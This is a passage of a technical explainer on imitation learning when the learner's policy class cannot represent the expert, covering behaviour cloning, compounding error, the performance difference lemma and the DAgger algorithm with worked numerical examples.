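# Imitation learning when the learner's policy class cannot represent the expert

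## What it means for the expert to lie outside the policy class

In imitation learning, a program called the learner acquires a skill by copying an expert, such as a human driver, an existing controller or a larger neural network. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that engineers use this approach when demonstrating a task is easier or safer than writing its goal down as a formula. Much of the theory concerns learners that could copy their expert exactly with enough data. Many real learners could not, for example because their network is too small or because the expert saw something that the learner's camera does not show. These learners still make some error however much data they have, and the training objective determines where that error occurs.

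### States, actions and costs

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process, which divides it into steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the position and speed of a car. The learner takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state that depends only on s and a, perhaps with some randomness. An episode lasts for a horizon of H steps. Every action has a cost between 0 and 1. In a driving task, the cost might be 1 for each step off the road and 0 otherwise.

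A policy π maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The expert's policy is π*. J(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under π, and lower is better. In imitation learning, the learner typically observes the expert's behavior but not these costs, so imitation relies on the assumption that acting like the expert will cost about the same.

A policy also determines which states come up. Its state distribution, d_π, is the frequency of each state, averaged over the H steps of an episode, when π is in control. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, give the recipe for drawing a state from it: pick a step number between 1 and H at random, run π from the start, and take the state at that step. Total cost is then H times the average cost of a step under this distribution:

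J(π) = H · E[C(s, a)], with s drawn from d_π and a from π(s).

If a car spends an average of 5 steps of a 100-step episode off the road, d_π gives off-road states a weight of 0.05, and J(π) is 5. A better driver's d_π gives those states less weight.

### Policy classes

Practical algorithms search only some of the conceivable policies. A designer chooses a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The policy class Π is the set of all policies the formula can produce with different parameter values.

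A linear steering rule is about the simplest case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used one to drive a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart, with a human player as the expert. They shrank each game image to 25 by 19 pixels and took three colour values per pixel, giving a list x of 1,425 numbers. The steering command was wᵀx + b, a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant b. Each choice of the 1,425 weights and the constant is one policy, and Π contains all of them. Under any one policy in Π, brightening a given pixel by a given amount shifts the steering by the same amount whatever the rest of the image shows. No policy in Π can therefore treat a dark patch as a wall in one scene and as a harmless shadow in another if only the surrounding pixels distinguish the two.

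A neural network feeds weighted sums like this one through a simple nonlinear function and then into further weighted sums, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with two hidden layers on four standard control tasks. In one of them, CartPole, the policy receives four numbers (the position and speed of a cart, and the angle and angular speed of a pole standing on it) and pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Such a network has 4,610 parameters with 64 units in each hidden layer and one output per action, but only 22 with two units in each hidden layer. Both are parametric policy classes for the same task, but the smaller network can represent a much narrower range of policies.

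### Realizable and misspecified

A problem is realizable if the expert's policy is in Π, and misspecified if it is not. The term "agnostic" describes what someone assumes about the problem. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) calls the setting realizable when the learner knows in advance that the class contains the expert's policy, and agnostic otherwise. A guarantee for the agnostic setting therefore covers both realizable and misspecified problems.

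Definitions vary slightly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a problem well-specified if some policy in the class produces the same distribution over whole episodes as the expert. This is weaker than requiring a match in every state, because the policy may do anything in states the expert never reaches. A perfect copy of the expert never reaches those states either, so the difference matters only for an imperfect copy, which may well reach them.

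*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) splits the gap between learner and expert into three kinds of error. Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the best parameters, and finite-sample error when there are too few demonstrations. More computation or data reduces these two, but not misspecification error, which depends only on the expert and the policy class Π. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) expresses misspecification error as the statistical distance between the expert's episodes and those of the closest policy in Π. Any algorithm that returns a policy in Π ends up at least this far from the expert.

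The floor limits how closely the learner can match the expert, but it does not directly limit how well the learner can do the task. Suppose an expert passes some obstacles on the left and others on the right, in a pattern too intricate for a small network to represent, and both sides are equally safe. A learner that always passes on the left disagrees with the expert much of the time but is just as safe. Misspecification does harm when the policy class cannot reproduce behaviour that the task needs.

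### Three ways to end up outside the class

The simplest cause is that the learner has too little capacity. The usual case is distillation, in which engineers train a small language model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Viano and colleagues tested a small-scale version, using an expert network with 64 units per hidden layer and learners of the same depth with widths from 64 down to 2. They tried behaviour cloning, which the next part describes, and DAgger, which also asks the expert what to do in states the learner itself has reached. Both methods did well in all four tasks at full width and deteriorated as the learner shrank. Viano and colleagues use width as a proxy for what a network can represent, but a narrow network may also be harder to train, so misspecification may not explain all of the decline. Designers sometimes knowingly accept limited capacity, since a very flexible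 model can fit the noise in a small dataset.

A second cause is information that the expert has and the learner lacks. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, illustrate this with an agent that must cross a grid while avoiding obstacles. The expert sees every neighbouring cell, but the learner sees only the three in front of it. Two situations can therefore look identical to the learner even though the expert acts differently in each. The learner has to respond to both in the same way, so if such pairs occur, its imitation loss stays above zero however large its network is. For example, if the expert goes left in one situation and right in the other, and the two are equally common, the learner is wrong at least half the time in those situations.

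The third cause is a restriction on the form of the learner's policy or on the actions available to it. A policy that sees only the current observation cannot copy an expert whose choice depends on what happened ten steps earlier. For robots, the restriction is often physical. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball from a person who can jump higher than it can. No setting of the policy's parameters produces the dunk, so ideally the robot would learn a layup instead. They also point out that the problem partly remains even when a human operator records the demonstrations by remotely controlling the same model of robot, because wear and manufacturing flaws change the dimensions of individual machines.

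The causes can also combine. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) built a one-fifth-scale off-road car and trained it to imitate a planning program that relied on satellite positioning and motion sensors costing more than $6,000. The learner was a neural network that had to react at once, without planning, using a camera and wheel-speed sensors that cost less than $500.

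### Recorded experts and experts who answer questions

Behaviour cloning is the oldest and simplest imitation method. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy to states labelled with the expert's actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* sets out the procedure in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose the form of the policy, choose a loss that measures disagreement with the expert, and adjust the parameters to minimise the total loss on the demonstrations. With unlimited data, behaviour cloning selects the policy in Π with the lowest average loss over states drawn from d_π*, the expert's state distribution.

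Behaviour cloning can work very well in the realizable case. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) re-examined the benchmarks then used to compare imitation methods and found them realizable and simple enough for plain behaviour cloning to solve. Success on those benchmarks was therefore weak evidence of how well a method works when its policy class cannot represent the expert.

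Behaviour cloning needs only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, which pair the states the expert visited with the actions it took there. If the expert can be queried, the learner can also ask what the expert would do in other states, including those the learner reached through its own mistakes. Pan and colleagues had such an expert, because their planning program could compute a command for whatever situation the car was in. A large language model can also be queried this way when a smaller model is trained to imitate it.

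Human experts are much less convenient to query. A driver on a dirt track relies on constant feedback from the car, and Pan and colleagues note that a single video frame lacks the information about motion that the driver would need to name the right command. Spencer and colleagues also consider live querying impractical in many settings with human experts. Some queries also waste the expert's time. Judah and colleagues give the example of a bicycle that has already begun to fall and can no longer be saved from crashing.

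### Losses, surrogates and convexity

A loss measures how much a policy's action in a state differs from the expert's. The most direct choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the actions match and 1 if they differ. Its average over states is the mismatch rate. Suppose a kart can only hold its wheel at one fixed setting b, while the expert steers 0 on straights and 1 in bends. If nine states in ten are straights, b = 0 has a mismatch rate of 0.1.

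A surrogate loss is a quantity that is easier to minimise than the mismatch rate or the task's real cost and is used in its place. The mismatch rate is hard to minimise because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged, which gives no indication of which direction would reduce it. The squared loss, (b − expert's action)², does indicate a direction. If the expert's action is 1, raising b from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.81. Other common surrogates are the hinge loss, for choices such as whether to press a button, and the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action.

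A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The function b² is convex, for example. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill approaches the lowest value. The 0-1 loss against an expert action of 1 is not convex, because it is 1 at b = 0 and 0 at b = 1 but still 1 at the midpoint, where the line's height is one half. Convexity also depends on which quantity varies. The squared loss of a linear steering rule is convex in the rule's weights, but the same loss applied to a neural network is generally not convex in the network's weights.

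### When some error is unavoidable

The crude kart is misspecified because no single b matches the expert on both straights and bends. Its average squared loss on the expert's states is 0.9b² + 0.1(b − 1)², which is smallest at b = 0.1. That setting never matches the expert, so its mismatch rate is 1. Minimising the mismatch rate instead gives b = 0, which matches the expert on the straights but fails in every bend. On a track where half the states are bends, minimising the squared loss gives b = 0.5. If the expert steered 0 everywhere, the class would contain the expert's policy, and both losses would give b = 0 on either track.

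With enough data, the choice of loss and the mix of states in the average matter little in a realizable problem, but they determine which policy is learned in a misspecified one. Spencer and colleagues describe the task in such cases as deploying "finite model resources", and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues stress that some of the mistakes open to a limited learner are far worse than others. Neither the squared loss nor the mismatch rate measures how harmful a mistake is. In the kart example, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reflect how often the expert meets a bend. They do not describe the states the learner meets, because a kart that holds its wheel at 0.1 soon leaves the straight for places where the expert has never been.

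## Counting errors on the expert's states or on the learner's own

Behaviour cloning averages the imitation loss over the expert's states. If ℓ(s, π) is the loss of policy π in state s, it looks for the policy in Π that minimises

E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π*.

The alternative is to average over the states that π itself visits, and to minimise

E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_π.

This is the on-policy objective. Ross and colleagues treat it as the actual goal of imitation, because a policy in use visits the states its own actions lead to, not the expert's. The two formulas differ by one asterisk, but the on-policy one is much harder to work with because changing π changes both the loss in each state and which states the policy visits.

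The choice makes no difference in a realizable problem, at least with unlimited data. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and Π contains the expert's policy. That policy has zero loss under both objectives. Any other policy with zero loss on the expert's states also has zero loss on its own states, because it copies the expert from the first step and never leaves the expert's states.

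Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) checked this on language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*. They improved a small model with reinforcement learning, then used it as the expert for a fresh copy of the original model. Expert and learner had the same architecture, so the learner's class contained the expert's policy. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, behaviour cloning brought the copy up to the expert's accuracy. Training the copy on its own answers, with the expert scoring them, gave no better accuracy and was no faster. On one of the mathematics sets, cloning a much stronger outside model left the learner well short of that expert. On-policy training was not tried with the outside expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have closed the gap.

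When Π leaves the expert out, the learner's states and the expert's can come apart, and the two objectives can then favour different policies.

### The drifting car

Suppose a car is either at the centre of its lane or at the edge. At each step the driver either holds the wheel or steers back. The car drifts from the centre to the edge with probability 0.1 whatever the driver does. Steering back returns the car from the edge to the centre, and holding leaves it at the edge. The expert holds at the centre and steers back at the edge.

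The learner cannot observe the car's position and can only steer back with the same fixed probability p at every step. Its policy class contains one policy for each p between 0 and 1, but not the expert's policy.

Over a long episode, the car must enter the edge as often as it leaves. The expert leaves after a single step, so the share e of its time at the edge satisfies e = 0.1(1 − e), which gives e = 1/11, or about 0.091. The learner disagrees with the expert with probability p at the centre and 1 − p at the edge. Its mismatch rate on the expert's states is therefore

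(p + 0.1(1 − p)) / 1.1.

This is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 0.091. Behaviour cloning therefore produces a car that never steers back, and that agrees with the demonstrations 91% of the time. When this car drives itself, it stays at the centre for ten steps on average, then drifts to the edge and remains there. It disagrees with the expert at every step at the edge, so its long-run mismatch rate on its own states is 1.

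For the on-policy objective, the share of time at the edge depends on p. A learner at the edge leaves with probability p, so p · e = 0.1(1 − e), and e = 0.1/(p + 0.1). The mismatch rate on the learner's own states is

(p² + 0.1(1 − p)) / (p + 0.1).

Long division turns this into p − 0.2 + 0.12/(p + 0.1). Its slope is zero when (p + 0.1)² = 0.12, so the minimum loss is about 0.393, at p ≈ 0.246.

| Probability p of steering back | Share of time at the edge | Mismatch rate on the expert's states | Mismatch rate on the learner's own states |
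|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best for cloning) | 1 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.5 |
| 0.246 (best on-policy) | 0.289 | 0.293 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

On fresh demonstrations, the car that never steers back would score best, and the on-policy optimum would score about three times worse. More demonstrations would only confirm this ranking. The class contains a policy that steers back from the edge, but the expert is at the edge so rarely that steering back carries almost no weight in the demonstrations.

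Similarly, according to Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), the cloned linear steering rule in Super Tux Kart failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of training data fixed this. Its error on held-out demonstrations was close to its training error, so overfitting was not the cause. With the same number of labelled examples, DAgger quickly reduced the failures to nearly zero. The policy class therefore evidently contained a rule that could drive well, but cloning had not selected it.

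### The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma relates the mismatch rate, which counts disagreements, to J(π), which adds up the costs of the task. Kakade and Langford proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) for tasks with discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. Viano and colleagues trace it to Howard's 1960 work. For a fixed number of steps, the proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time.

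Take an episode of three steps, and write L for a step under the learner's control and E for a step under the expert's. The learner's total cost is J(LLL) and the expert's is J(EEE). With two intermediate runs, the difference becomes

J(LLL) − J(EEE) = [J(LLL) − J(LLE)] + [J(LLE) − J(LEE)] + [J(LEE) − J(EEE)].

So far we have only added and subtracted the same two numbers. In the middle bracket, the learner controls step 1 in both runs, so both reach step 2 with the learner's distribution over states. At step 2, one run takes the learner's action and the other takes the expert's, and the expert controls step 3 in both. The bracket is therefore the expected extra cost of one learner action in a state the learner reached, with the expert in control afterwards. The other two brackets have the same form for steps 3 and 1.

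To write this for any horizon, let Q*_t(s, a) be the expected cost from step t to the end when the action at step t is a and the expert acts from then on. The expert advantage is the extra cost of a compared with the expert's own action:

A*_t(s, a) = Q*_t(s, a) − Q*_t(s, π*(s)).

Adding up the H brackets gives the lemma:

The difference J(π) − J(π*) equals the sum over t = 1, …, H of E[A*_t(s, a)], where s is drawn from the distribution of states the learner visits at step t and a is drawn from π(s).

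Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, derives the discounted version recursively, splitting off the first step, then the second, and so on. Either way, the result is an exact equation that holds whatever policies Π contains. The expert need not be optimal, so some advantages may be negative, and a learner can even have a lower cost than its expert.

The drifting car provides a check on the lemma. Let each step at the edge cost 1 and each step at the centre cost nothing. Steering back at the centre then disagrees with the expert but has an advantage of zero. Holding at the edge has an advantage of about 0.909 when many steps remain, which is one extra step at the edge minus a small correction for the chance that the car would have drifted there anyway. At p = 0.246 the learner is at the edge 0.289 of the time and holds there with probability 0.754. The lemma therefore gives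 an extra cost per step of 0.289 × 0.754 × 0.909 = 0.198, which equals the gap between the learner's edge share of 0.289 and the expert's of 0.091.

### A linear bound and a quadratic one

An imitation learner usually knows neither the costs nor the advantages. It can still use the lemma if no single mistake is too expensive. Let μ, the recoverability constant, be the largest expert advantage of any action in any state the learner can reach. An action that matches the expert's has an advantage of zero, and a mismatched one has an advantage of at most μ. Each term of the sum is then at most μ times the probability of a mismatch at that step. If ε is the mismatch rate on the learner's own states, the H terms together give

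J(π) − J(π*) ≤ μHε.

Ross and colleagues proved this in 2011 for any policy with a known loss on its own states, regardless of how the policy was found. The bound also holds when ε is the average of a surrogate loss, such as the hinge loss, that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss.

Demonstrations supply a different ε, the mismatch rate on the expert's states. The argument for this case puts the expert first in the intermediate runs: EEE, EEL, ELL, LLL. Neighbouring runs now share the expert's states up to the step where they differ, which is where the demonstrations measure the error. But the learner controls everything that follows. The price of a mismatch is whatever it costs when the learner has to get out of trouble by itself, and the demonstrations contain no information about that. With costs between 0 and 1, the only safe assumption is that a mistake may spoil the whole remainder of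 the episode, at a price of up to H. The sum of H such terms gives

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ H²ε.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established this quadratic growth for behaviour cloning. Kakade and Langford had described a related difficulty in reinforcement learning as a "measure mismatch". A policy may look nearly impossible to improve in the states it visits, even though large improvements remain in states that only a better policy would visit.

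The two bounds use different values of ε, and under misspecification the on-policy value may well be larger. For the drifting car, the best achievable ε is 0.091 on the expert's states and 0.393 on the learner's own. With the edge cost above, μ is 1, so the on-policy guarantee, 0.393H, is smaller than the cloning guarantee, 0.091H², once H exceeds about 4.3. At H = 100, the on-policy guarantee is 39 and the cloning guarantee is 909, which is useless because a 100-step episode can cost at most 100.

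These are upper bounds, and the actual cost may be far lower. The on-policy optimum's extra cost is 0.198 per step, half the bound, because nearly half of its mismatches are harmless steering at the centre. A policy with p = 1 would match the expert's cost exactly, since it always leaves the edge at once, yet its mismatch rate is 0.909. The on-policy objective corrects which states are counted but still treats every mismatch as equally bad. Losses weighted by the expert advantage address this defect.

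Spencer and colleagues show that if the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its mismatch rate on its own states is at most Cε, where ε is its mismatch rate on the expert's states. The extra cost of cloning is then at most μHCε or H²ε, whichever is smaller. The cloned car spends all its time at the edge, where the expert spends one step in eleven, so C is 11. The bound on the car's mismatch rate is therefore 11 × 0.091, or 1, which equals its actual rate. If the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, no finite C exists. Spencer and colleagues call misspecified problems of this sort the hard regime and say that the learner must query the expert there.

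### How errors compound

The quadratic bound describes compounding error. Suppose a learned driving policy steers slightly wrong and the car moves off the centre line. The camera now shows a view that is rare or absent in the demonstrations, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too, which can take the car to even less familiar views. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) gives a formula for the simplest version. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each of H steps, and a mistake at step h spoils all H − h steps after it, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most ε times (H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 0, which is εH(H − 1)/2.

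Errors can also compound because of what the policy takes as input. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that receives its own previous action as an input. In the demonstrations, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the previous action predicts the current one well. A policy that relies on it has a low error on recorded data. When that policy drives, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes an input to the next step and leads to more braking.

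The quadratic growth is easier to see when the car drifts less often. If the chance of drifting is 0.001 instead of 0.1 and the car starts at the centre, cloning still gives p = 0. In an episode of 100 steps, this policy would disagree with the expert about 0.1 times on the expert's states, but it disagrees 4.8 times on average on its own states. Doubling the episode to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 and nearly quadruples the second, to 18.6. The growth is quadratic because a longer episode gives the car more chances to drift and also more time at the edge afterwards. It must eventually slow, because a policy can disagree with the expert at most once per step. At the original drift rate, the cloned car is already near that limit, with about 90 mismatches in 100 steps.

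Bagnell suggests reading H in these formulas as the effective horizon, meaning how long the consequences of one mistake can last, rather than as the literal number of decisions. A car that drives for hours has a short effective horizon if its policy recovers from mistakes within seconds.

In some problems, cloning does as badly as the quadratic bound allows, up to a constant factor. *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) describes a game along these lines. Each round shows a picture of a 0 or a 1, and the player presses one of two buttons labeled 0 and 1. In the first round, the correct button is the one pictured. In later rounds, it is the one pictured if the previous correct button was 0, and the other one if it was 1. A learner that has picked up this rule from a flawless expert treats the button it pressed last as the previous correct button. After one slip, it presses the wrong button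 every round until a second slip corrects it, and the expert's record contains no example of how to recover.

Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem with this structure, published by Kääriäinen in 2006. With a slip probability of ε per round, the expected number of mistakes over H rounds is

H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with one for a player who could see the previous right answer.

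Misspecified language models have a similar problem. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that next-token prediction, which is behaviour cloning applied to text, can do worse than the best model in the class by a factor that grows with sequence length.

### When the expert can recover

The on-policy bound improves on the quadratic one only if μ is small compared with H. Duisterhof and colleagues illustrate the difference with two walks. A wrong step on a wide, flat field does almost no harm because the walker steps back, but the same step on a narrow mountain ridge may be fatal, so two learners who make mistakes at the same rate could fare very differently.

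μ also doesn't depend on the learner's ability. Its definition assumes that the expert takes over after the mistake, so it measures how well an expert can recover in that task. If the expert always recovers within k steps of any wrong action, μ is at most about k. Ross and colleagues give a more general condition, rapid mixing, under which the effect of an early mistake on later states shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If the effect halves at each step, the total extra cost is at most about 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, however long the episode. When the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, μ is exactly 1, because the wrong action is one disagreement and the expert adds none after taking over.

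At the other extreme, one action decides the whole episode. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, a 2020 paper, uses a three-state problem to show that the quadratic growth of cloning's cost is unavoidable in the worst case. The problem has a start state and two absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. Suppose that one absorbing state is free and the other costs 1 per step, and that the learner goes the wrong way with probability 0.1 but matches the expert in both absorbing states. In an episode of 100 steps, the learner can make a mistake only on the first step, so the mismatch rate ε is 0.1/100 = 0.001. The expected extra cost is about 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals H²ε.

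On-policy training does not help in this problem. The learner's mismatch rate on its own states is also 0.001, because it can err only at the start and agrees with the expert afterwards. The recoverability constant μ is about 100, the same as H, so the bound μHε is again 10. After taking the wrong branch, the learner can query the expert at every remaining step, but the answers will not reduce the cost. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows more generally that when μ is of order H, an error rate of κ on a single state can produce an extra cost of order κH², even if the expert can be queried throughout.

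*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, with a limited number of episodes and no further assumptions about the task, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, not even one that queries the expert as it acts. The growth can be avoided under further assumptions, such as a small μ. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning with the logarithmic loss can also avoid the horizon penalty when the class contains the expert.

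Both bounds also count mismatches, which suits actions chosen from a short list. If the action is a real number, such as a steering angle, even a good learner almost never matches the expert exactly, so its mismatch rate is close to 1 and the bounds are uninformative. Measuring the distance between the two actions avoids this problem, but small distances can grow. In an unstable system that doubles any deviation at each step, an error of one millimetre exceeds a metre after ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with H, even when the demonstrations are much longer than the task. H² is therefore not a safe estimate of cloning's worst-case error in continuous control.

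## Turning the objective into a sequence of supervised problems

Supervised learning fits a policy to a fixed set of labelled states, but in the on-policy objective the states depend on the policy being evaluated. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, handles this by training in rounds. Each round is an ordinary supervised problem that fits a policy to a fixed set of states, and running that policy then shows which states come up next. It is less obvious why solving a series of these problems should produce a policy that does well on the states it visits itself. Under misspecification, the guarantee also contains a term that more training may never remove.

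### Why direct minimisation can fail

Ross and colleagues point out that the on-policy objective can be non-convex even if the loss is convex in π for every state, because the policy affects both the loss and the states over which the loss is averaged.

Two steps are enough to see it. Suppose a learner chooses between actions 0 and 1 and plays 1 with the same probability p at both steps. The expert plays 0 first. At the second step, the expert plays 1 if the first action was 1, and 0 if it was 0. In each state the learner's mismatch probability is either p or 1 − p, which is a straight line in p and therefore convex. The expected number of mismatches in an episode is

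p + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 3p − 2p².

The first term is the mismatch at step 1. The second covers a learner that plays 1 and then does not repeat it, and the third covers a learner that plays 0 and then switches to 1.

This curve is 0 at p = 0, where the learner behaves exactly like the expert. It rises to 1.125 at p = 0.75, then falls to 1 at p = 1. An algorithm that starts at p = 0.9 and moves downhill therefore ends at p = 1, where the learner always gets the first step wrong and the second one right. Lowering p slightly from 1 sometimes corrects the first step, but it causes errors at the second step about twice as often.

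In real tasks, it is also hard to find which small change to the policy would lower the objective, because the change shifts the states the policy visits. That shift depends on the environment's dynamics, which are usually unknown, so the learner can only run the policy and observe the results.

### Holding the states fixed

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) separates the policy's two roles by writing the loss as a function of two policies, F(π′, π). Running π′ determines the states, and π is scored on its actions in those states. The on-policy objective is F(π, π).

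In the two-step example, let the driver play 1 with probability q and the scored policy with probability p. The expected number of mismatches is then

F(q, p) = q + 2(1 − q)p.

Setting q = p gives 3p − 2p² again. With q fixed at 0.9, however, the loss is 0.9 + 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 0. Supervised training on the states of the p = 0.9 learner therefore goes directly to the right answer, even though the full objective falls as p increases from 0.9.

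The round loss applies this idea to a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, and so on. In round n, π_n drives, and any policy π in the class has the loss

F_n(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_{π_n}.

The states no longer depend on π, so F_n is convex whenever the loss is convex at every state. *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning* (Yan, Boots and Cheng, 2020) adds that sample estimates of the gradient are less noisy for F_n than for the on-policy objective.

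Some earlier methods also trained on states that the learner had reached. Forward training, from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, fits a separate policy for every step of the episode. In Bagnell's example of a car, the learned policies drive the first k − 1 steps, then the teacher takes over, and the policy for step k learns from what the teacher does there. The earlier policies no longer change, so the distribution of states at step k stays fixed. But a 1,000-step task needs 1,000 policies, and training cannot stop until it has fitted them all.

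*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) presents SEARN, a more gradual algorithm for tasks such as labelling each word of a sentence with its part of speech. SEARN begins with a policy that reads the correct answers off the training labels. Each round trains a new classifier on the states that the current policy reaches, then mixes the two. At every decision, the mixed policy uses the new classifier with a set probability and the old policy otherwise.

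Ross and Bagnell's SMILe works in a similar way but starts from the expert. With a mixing rate of α, the expert still makes a share (1 − α)^n of the decisions after n rounds. The theory requires α of order 1/H² and a number of rounds of order H² log H, or about 46,000 rounds for a 100-step task before any constant factor. The finished policy also still selects its early, poorly trained members at random, so it makes some bad choices that the later members would not.

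### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger returns a single policy from the class. In its basic form it runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π_1 in Π.
2. Run π_n for a few episodes and record every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to D, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train a policy on the whole of D with any suitable supervised method. This is π_{n+1}. Go back to line 2.
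6. After N rounds, return whichever of the policies does best in a validation run.

Line 3 adds the expert's answers to the dataset but does not use them to steer the car. If the learner is heading for the edge of the road, it keeps going, and the dataset gains examples of what the expert would do at the edge. Line 4 keeps the old data, which, as Bagnell notes, stops later policies from forgetting situations that earlier ones had learned to handle.

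In an optional variant of line 2, the car takes the expert's action with probability β_n at each step of round n, and the learner's action otherwise. Usually β_1 is 1, which makes the first round identical to behaviour cloning. Ross and colleagues suggest either setting β_n to 0 from the second round on or shrinking it by a constant factor each round. The expert's occasional actions help because early policies make so many mistakes that they may otherwise spend most of an episode in states a better policy would never see.

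The expert's help has to decrease over the rounds because the final policy will act without it. Even a little help considerably changes which states are visited in a long episode. If the expert acts with probability β_n at each step, the chance that it never acts in H steps is (1 − β_n)^H. If β_n starts at 1 and halves every round, it is 1/128 in round 8, and the learner chooses every action in only 46% of 100-step episodes. By round 12, it does so in 95% of them. The guarantee from Ross and colleagues requires the average of β_n over all rounds to approach zero.

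### Why aggregation is a form of online learning

The theory behind DAgger comes from online learning, which studies repeated decisions under changing losses. In every round a player commits to a choice and only afterwards learns the loss function for that round. The losses may change in any way at all, so the player cannot hope for a small total. A fairer standard is the best single choice in hindsight, and the player's regret is the shortfall against it. For imitation learning, the choices are policies and the losses are the round losses:

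Regret = [F_1(π_1) + … + F_N(π_N)] − min over π in Π of [F_1(π) + … + F_N(π)].

An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret divided by N goes to zero as N grows.

Follow-the-leader is a simple online strategy that picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all the rounds so far. DAgger does this. The data from round i are a sample of the states that π_i visits, so the average loss of a policy π on them estimates F_i(π). If every round contributes the same amount of data, the policy that fits the whole dataset best also minimises F_1(π) + … + F_n(π), up to sampling error. Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Interactive Imitation Learning*, equate data aggregation with follow-the-leader.

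In the kart example, the learner can only hold the wheel at a fixed setting b, while the expert always steers either 0 or 1. Under the squared loss, the best b for a dataset is the average expert action in it. Suppose the kart starts with b = 0 and the expert steers 1 in half of the states the kart visits. Training then gives b = 0.5. With this setting, the kart visits different states, where the expert steers 1 only 30% of the time. If both rounds contribute equally many states, training on the combined data gives b = 0.4.

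| Round | Setting b | Share of visited states where the expert steers 1 | Loss of this setting | Loss of b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Total | | | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The best single setting for all three rounds is b = 0.4, so the regret is 0.99 − 0.72 = 0.27.

Cheng and Boots sketch the proof that follow-the-leader keeps regret low. After each round, they compare the old and new leaders' total losses through that round. The old leader's total may be slightly higher, and the regret is at most the sum of these differences. In the table, the total loss for b = 0 is 0.25 higher than for b = 0.5 after round 1, and the total for b = 0.5 is 0.02 higher than for b = 0.4 after round 2. The leader does not change after round 3, so the differences add up to 0.27.

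They shrink because round n is only one of n rounds in the total, and a single round can hardly move the minimum of a long sum. To make this precise, Cheng and Boots assume that the round loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The difference after round n is then at most a constant divided by n. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is at most ln N + 1, the average regret is at most

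(G²/2α) · (ln N + 1)/N,

where α measures the curvature and G is the steepest slope of the loss. For the kart, α and G are both 2, so after 100 rounds the average regret is at most 0.056. Convexity matters here: Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, proved that for the raw mismatch rate, no method that always plays a member of the class can guarantee low regret in general.

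### From low regret to a good policy

It takes only a few lines to get from regret to the on-policy objective. F_n(π_n) is the loss of π_n on the states that π_n itself visits, which is precisely what the on-policy objective measures. Dividing the definition of regret by N and rearranging gives

average of F_n(π_n) = Regret/N + min over π in Π of the average of F_n(π).

The best of N numbers is no larger than their average. At least one of the policies π_1, …, π_N therefore has a loss on its own states of at most

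Regret/N + policy class bias,

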